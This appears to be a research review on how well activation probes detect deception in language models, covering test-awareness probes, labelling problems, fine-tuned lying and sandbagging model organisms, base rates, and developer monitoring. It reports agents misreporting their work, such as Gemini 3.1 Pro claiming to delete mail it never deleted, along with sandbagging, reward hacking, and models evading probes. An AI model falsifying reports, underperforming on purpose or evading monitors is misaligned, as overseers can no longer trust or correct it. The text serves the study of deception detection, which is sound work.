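A deception probe might instead measure whether the model appears to be in a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in test contexts. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

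They then applied it to four datasets from research on deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts and 80.6% of the role-play prompts as tests, but only 37% of the AI Liar entries. They suggest that the AI Liar entries look more natural because they are short and describe realistic situations.

If every prompt in a dataset looks like a test, partly detecting tests cannot help a probe rank the lies in that dataset above the honest replies. It could still inflate recall when the threshold comes from Alpaca, because the probe would score the insider-trading lies higher than ordinary Alpaca answers. The probe would also flag many honest replies to insider-trading prompts. Researchers can check for this by reporting the false-positive rate on honest replies from the deception dataset as well as on Alpaca.

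The AUROC can also be misleading if the lies look more like a test than the honest replies do. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this in conversations where another model had written the deceptive and honest replies, but they say it needs more investigation.

The 100% figure needs caution because a probe for tests can have its own aliasing problem. Benchmark questions usually have a more rigid format than real users' messages, so the probe may be detecting format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context from format in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining each context with each format. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

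| Prompts | Trained on benchmarks and user messages only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently responds to the format. The second separates evaluation from deployment in both formats, but that doesn't prove it recognises an evaluation. All the conversational evaluation prompts come from one dialogue dataset, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote all the user messages, so the probe could have learned to recognise these sources. Devbunova's result doesn't refute the 100% figure from Nguyen and colleagues, who used another model and other training data. But they noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structured formatting.

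Smith and colleagues found related evidence without probes by asking several Google models whether they would expect to meet certain system prompts in real use. Most of the models judged prompts from most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked for the most probable job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

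### When the label may be wrong

A model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. If it isn't, labeling its reply deceptive is wrong, whatever the probe detects. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance the script called for, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to mislead a real person.

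A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, its answer was honest, but anyone comparing it with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie. Convincing Game, one of the Liars' Bench datasets, relies on a similar set-up. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt almost always made it identify itself correctly.

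In other cases, the model gives a false answer but openly says that it is false. In an early version of the harm-pressure dataset, which has since changed, the user asked a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help create a bioweapon, and allowed only a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. This seems to have been a way of refusing while still following the format, rather than an attempt to fool the user.

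Levinstein and Herrmann discussed such problems earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. These problems all arise because a lie detector must track what the model believes when it speaks, and researchers usually infer this from what it says elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suggest treating a belief as whatever best predicts the model's behaviour across situations. This is harder to apply to language models than to animals. A biologist can assume that an animal wants food and safety and work out its beliefs from its actions, but nobody knows what a language model wants, and a chatbot's only actions are its statements.

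Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem of labelling deception reliably and find none sufficient. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception avoids judgements about intent, but still requires knowing what the model believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are usually clear, but deception that the model does not write down gets labelled honest. A detector tested on these labels might respond only to deception that a reader of the reasoning could already see. Studying agents helps because their actions can contradict their words, although such behaviour often has other explanations. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that detectors trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without reliably labelled examples of strategic deception.

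### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Fine-tuning a model to lie about a topic the researchers choose may give cleaner labels, but only if the model believes what it denies, because otherwise the denial isn't a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they are supposed to deny.

Mislabelled organisms make both good and bad results hard to interpret. Suppose half of the replies labelled as lies are trained reflexes, and the organism doesn't believe anything that contradicts them. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above every honest reply but rank the reflexes at random, giving an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A detector that recognised only the trained phrasing could score 1.

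To avoid this problem, they wrote a system prompt describing each hidden behaviour and how to deny it, and collected a reasoning model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model made small corrections. They then fine-tuned the original model on these replies without the system prompt.

This training included reasoning that stated the belief, so finding the belief in a model's reasoning afterwards was only weak evidence that the model held it. The tests on new tasks matter more. The organisms that underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. On average, the gender organisms acted on the intended belief more often than a gender organism from Liars' Bench, which did so 49% of the time. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, since some tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on the user's gender.

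This makes the probes' poor results on these organisms more informative, because a lack of beliefs is unlikely to explain them. A detector that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each reply also did far worse on the organisms, as the contrast-pair probe did. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The organisms' training data was generated with a prompt, so they may also resemble prompted liars more than naturally deceptive models would.

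### Designs that make rival labels disagree

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from several of its correlates. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. They chose this broad definition for safety reasons and accept that such role-play is not a clear case of deception.

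In the initial setup, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt alone. The revised setup puts both answers after the same character prompt, which rules this out. But the true answer is now the unlikely one and also breaks the instructions, so a probe could still separate the answers by detecting either of those properties instead of deception.

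They also built three tests in which truth is opposed to one particular correlate:

- **Likelihood:** the context contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right answer breaks it. For example, the instruction asks for square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

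The table shows AUROCs on Llama for some of the probes. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe always ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
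| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Their new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes look good until both answers follow the same prompt, but then their scores invert. The third and fourth hardly change. von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures at least partly to correlates such as compliance, but their compliance test doesn't predict which probes fail. The fourth probe has the lowest compliance score in the table and the best result of the older probes under a shared prompt. The test may be too narrow, since a probe could react to the brackets rather than to disobedience in general.

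They train their new probe on true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Both the right and wrong answers appear under that prompt, labelled as true or false, so the probe can't succeed by tracking which answer the prompt demands or which is more likely. This is the same remedy as fitting on allies and rivals together. They acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those correlates. The score of 0.976 under the shared prompt is better evidence, since the training data contain no such characters.

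That design leaves another pair of labels confounded, falsehood and lying. The researchers discarded every question on which the default assistant was wrong, so the model's beliefs always match the facts. Questions on which the model is consistently mistaken would separate them, because a sincere mistake is false without being a lie.

The three special tests also don't cover every correlate of deception. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

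## How much reliance do such results justify in use?

A probe that responds to deception itself can still be a poor alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold and a good AUROC does not guarantee that any practical threshold works. For example, the contrast-pair probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on HP-KR flags none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which comes from Alpaca answers. Al Zami and colleagues found the same at layer 36, where the probe's AUROC is 0.967.

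### Why ranking well is not detecting

The AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator can only tolerate rates near the bottom of that range, where recall may be far below the average. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold with a false-positive rate of f then gives

recall = Φ( √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f) ),

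where Φ is the same normal-distribution function as before and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the lies at a 1% false-positive rate, even when the threshold comes from the right data.

Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, and a change that improves the ranking can make detection worse. Moving the contrast-pair probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raises its average AUROC over the five Liars' Bench datasets from 0.697 to 0.778. At the benchmark's threshold, however, the share of lies it flags falls from 49% to 28%. The share of honest answers it flags also falls, from 5% to about 3%, but its balanced accuracy still drops from 0.721 to 0.626.

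One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each dataset, using its honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues did this for six detectors. The table gives the averages over the five datasets for Llama at layer 40.

| Detector | Lies caught, 1% of honest answers flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended role-play direction | 47% | 68% | 77% | 41% | 3% |
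| Main detector (extended + knowledge) | 38% | 63% | 73% | 47% | 7% |
| Published role-play direction | 34% | 49% | 58% | 38% | 3% |
| Contrast-pair probe | 32% | 53% | 66% | 28% | 3% |
| Published + knowledge | 32% | 55% | 67% | 41% | 12% |
| Knowledge direction | 21% | 42% | 56% | 34% | 23% |

With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the best detector catches 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen, even though a different detector may be the best on each model. These results are also somewhat favourable, because the honest answers used to set each threshold come from the same dataset as the lies. An operator would need honest answers from the situations in which the model might lie, and may not know those situations in advance.

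The last column uses a threshold set on ordinary conversation, which flags 1% of Alpaca answers but about 3 to 23% of the benchmark's honest answers. At this threshold, the knowledge direction catches 34% of the lies, only 11 percentage points more than flagging 23% of replies at random would catch.

Small choices in scoring can also matter more for detection than for ranking. Scoring each reply by its highest-scoring token instead of the average over tokens raises the extended direction's AUROC only from 0.899 to 0.910. At the Alpaca threshold, though, it raises the share of lies flagged from 41% to 55%, and the share of honest answers flagged from 2.5% to about 5%.

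### A probe on agents' reports

The gap between ranking and detection also appears in a more realistic setting. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents on 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as clearing out a mailbox or returning an Amazon order. Each variant adds pressure, for example a notice from an authority or a tool that fails. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared what the agent told the user with the record of the agent's actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of mailbox queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In the benchmark, this is classed as falsification, an explicit claim that conflicts with the record.

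The researchers trained a linear probe for falsification and scored each trajectory, meaning an agent's complete run on one task, by its highest-scoring token. They tested it on 37 Gemini agent trajectories that contained falsification and 295 that did not. The AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 18.9% of the 37 at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

The recall figures correspond to 7, 21 and 37 of the 37 cases. Since 14 cases fall between the first two thresholds, a small error in setting the threshold could triple the recall or cut it by two thirds. With only 37 cases, the 95% interval around the 18.9% also runs from about 10% to 34%.

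The false-positive rate is measured per neutral turn, while recall is measured per trajectory. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn of an honest 16-turn trajectory had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of such trajectories (1 − 0.99¹⁶) would contain at least one.

The AUROC suggests that the real figure is much lower. Any honest trajectory above the 1% threshold scores higher than the 81.1% of falsifying trajectories below it. If the AUROC of 0.979 uses the same trajectory scores, only 2.1% of honest-falsifying pairs are in the wrong order, so at most 0.021/0.811 = 2.6% of honest trajectories, or 7 of the 295, can be above the threshold. Either the false alarms cluster in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns that set the threshold differ from those in the test. Reporting the false-positive rate per trajectory would remove the uncertainty.

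A more serious limit is that the activations don't come from the model that made the false reports. Zhang and colleagues fed the Gemini transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained the probe on its activations. The probe therefore can't detect anything about Gemini's internal state that the transcript doesn't reveal. It is in effect a text monitor, and it is well suited to detecting falsification because the transcript usually also contains the tool output that contradicts the report.

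Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They don't compare the probe with random directions, shuffled labels or a text classifier, so it is unclear how much the activations add to what a simpler method could detect from the transcript alone. They also don't say how they split the trajectories between training and testing. The 477 variants come from only 257 tasks, so variants of the same task could appear in both sets.

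### What an alarm means when lies are rare

Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe has a recall of 0.47 at a 1% false-positive rate, like the best detector on Llama. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 47 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, which is 999. Only 47 of the 1,046 alarms are true, or about 4.5%. In general, if π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

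share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With the same probe, 84% of alarms would be true if one response in ten were deceptive, but only 0.5% if one in 10,000 were. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of lies than an operator would expect in ordinary use. In Instructed Deception, for example, more than half of Llama's responses are lies. The rate of deception can also differ greatly between models. In *AgentDecept*, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's trajectories and in none of Claude Opus 5's 472, so an alarm from the same probe would be much more credible for Gemini than for Claude.

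Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If the operator blocked every flagged response, more than 95% of the blocked responses would be honest. But if people review the alarms, they find one lie for every 22 responses they read, compared with one in 1,000 if they read at random. A second automatic check that kept 80% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones would leave about 38 true and 20 false alarms. But the second check would have to make different mistakes from the probe, which is unlikely if both react to the same suspicious wording.

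The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.047%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be true without a second check. No result on Liars' Bench comes close to that.

The operator also can't learn much from the number of alarms about whether the model deceives at all. A model that never lied would trigger the probe on 1% of its responses, while the model in the example triggers it on 1.046%. To tell the two models apart, the operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

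### How precisely anyone knows the false-positive rate

Suppose a probe flags none of 300 honest responses. If its true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the result is just compatible with a rate of 1%, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms in every 100,000 honest responses. More generally, when a probe flags none of n honest responses, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest responses without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.047% takes about 6,400.

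A threshold that flags exactly 1% of a sample is also imprecise. The Alpaca set has 2,000 responses, so 20 of them determine the benchmark's threshold, and another 2,000 answers to similar instructions would give a slightly different threshold. The 95% interval for the true false-positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. If recall stayed at 0.47 in the earlier example, 7.3% of the alarms would be true at the low end of that interval and 3.0% at the high end.

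The interval is far wider for small datasets. Llama has only 100 honest answers in Convincing Game, so a single answer sets the 1% threshold, and the true rate could be from almost zero to about 5.4%. Convincing Game still gets a fifth of the weight in the 47% average recall.

These intervals also assume that the responses are independent. 300 honest responses from only ten scenarios would provide much less evidence about the false-positive rate in an eleventh.

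Sampling error matters less than the change in data between calibration and use. Sampling error can move the benchmark's threshold by about half a percentage point, whereas switching from Alpaca answers to honest answers in the deception datasets raised the false-positive rate to between 2.5% and 23%, depending on the detector. A larger sample of Alpaca answers would make the threshold more precise but not more suitable for the situations where lies occur. Even with the extended direction, which had a false-positive rate of 2.5% and recall of 41%, only about 1.6% of alarms would be true if one response in 1,000 were deceptive.

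### What developers report

No developer seems to have published a safety case in 2026 that relies on the measured error rates of a deception probe. Most public accounts of activation monitoring either describe a search for suspicious episodes or concern something other than deception.

The closest example in practice is from Anthropic, whose April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview devotes a section to large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning. According to an unofficial summary, *Section 4b*, the monitoring used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components that people can try to interpret. The features covered concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts, flagged those where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, grouped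 them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

The summary gives the cutoff for this pipeline but no null distribution, labelled held-out set or false-positive rate for the deception feature. A percentile cutoff is not a false-positive rate. If the percentile comes from the monitored transcripts, the pipeline flags the top 1% for each feature whether none of the transcripts contain deception or all of them do. Flagging a fixed share keeps review manageable and is a reasonable way to look for leads, but the number of flagged transcripts can't show how often the model deceives.

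A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes one of the flagged episodes. The model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The episode may well have deserved attention, but a text search for "dishonest" might also have found it, so the example doesn't show what the activations added.

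OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also added activation classifiers to its safeguards for GPT-5.6, to detect cyber abuse. These classifiers concern what users are trying to do, not whether the model is honest.

A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes that model's system card on another use of probes. In some capability tests, OpenAI uses probes to identify refusals and counts each refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do. If a probe mistakes a genuine failure for a refusal, the bound is higher than necessary, which errs on the side of caution, but if it misses a refusal, the bound may be too low. Recall therefore matters more for safety than the false-positive rate, though the quoted passage gives neither figure.

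Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says it found a clear internal signal of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It also says its probes can detect this efficiently, in real time and at scale. The opening summary gives no error rate or null to support these claims. Even good detection would not be enough to support the title, because a probe can reliably detect misbehaviour without the model knowing that it is misbehaving.

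A probe's error rate may not hold once a developer trains the model against that probe, even if the rate was accurately measured when the model had no pressure to evade the probe.

### Does a useful probe need a null?

A pragmatist could object that people want detectors in order to catch lies, so researchers should judge a probe by whether it helps them do so rather than by these tests. On this view, it doesn't matter if a random direction would score as well, since an operator could use the random direction instead. The base-rate example partly supports this objection. A probe that misses more than half of the lies and is wrong in 95% of its alarms still makes human review about 45 times as productive as random sampling.

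Work on other interpretability tools already follows this approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a model to describe activations in words and tests it partly on an auditing benchmark, where an AI agent must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines. The researchers also used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and used independent methods to check the hypotheses it suggested.

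*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence that probes are useful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe beat the monitor model on every agent. It also beat two methods that question the agent itself, one that asks it to monitor its own transcript and one that relies on its own report. These results held in both settings tested. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, the AUROCs of probes and monitors were closer together, though probes still did better on two of the three largest models. So AUROC can also understate a probe's practical advantage.

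Choosing the best probe for each agent somewhat inflates the probes' results. The effect is probably small compared with the largest gap of 25 to 28 percentage points, since the four types of probe usually scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on the larger models. But small differences in AUROC can accompany larger differences in recall, so choosing the probes on separate data would make the comparison more convincing.

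Relying on usefulness alone is risky because a test of usefulness can mislead for the same reason as an AUROC. Suppose an auditor reads 50 transcripts that a probe has flagged and finds a lie. If 5% of all transcripts contain a lie, the chance of finding at least one in 50 random transcripts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so the audit would probably have succeeded even with a useless probe. Similarly, a tool that describes activations could help an auditor just by prompting more hypotheses. One could test this by secretly giving some auditors descriptions from unrelated transcripts.

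Using a random direction also has a problem, because about half of them invert on HP-KR. An operator therefore needs labelled lies to find a direction that works, and that direction may well fail on the next kind of lie. A null distribution is useful even to someone who cares only about results, because it helps them judge whether a probe that succeeds on one test is likely to succeed elsewhere.

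*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic view that explanations are models people use for prediction and control, but argues that researchers should still test them against randomized networks and similar nulls. It calls passing such tests "a low bar". It also says researchers should state which task an explanation is for and report the remaining error and uncertainty on that task. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, participants at a meeting on deception research similarly pushed for researchers to document the setting in which they intend to use a method and what they know about how it transfers there.

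*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* goes further and advises against ever deploying a monitor whose probe was trained only on neutral contrast pairs. This seems too strict. A probe of that kind would have placed fifth among the 30 entries in Aletheia's Quest, so ruling it out in advance could lose a useful filter. A better rule would require a trial in the intended setting. Reviewers would receive equal numbers of transcripts selected by the probe, by a text filter and at random, without knowing which were which, and the operator would count the lies they found in each group.
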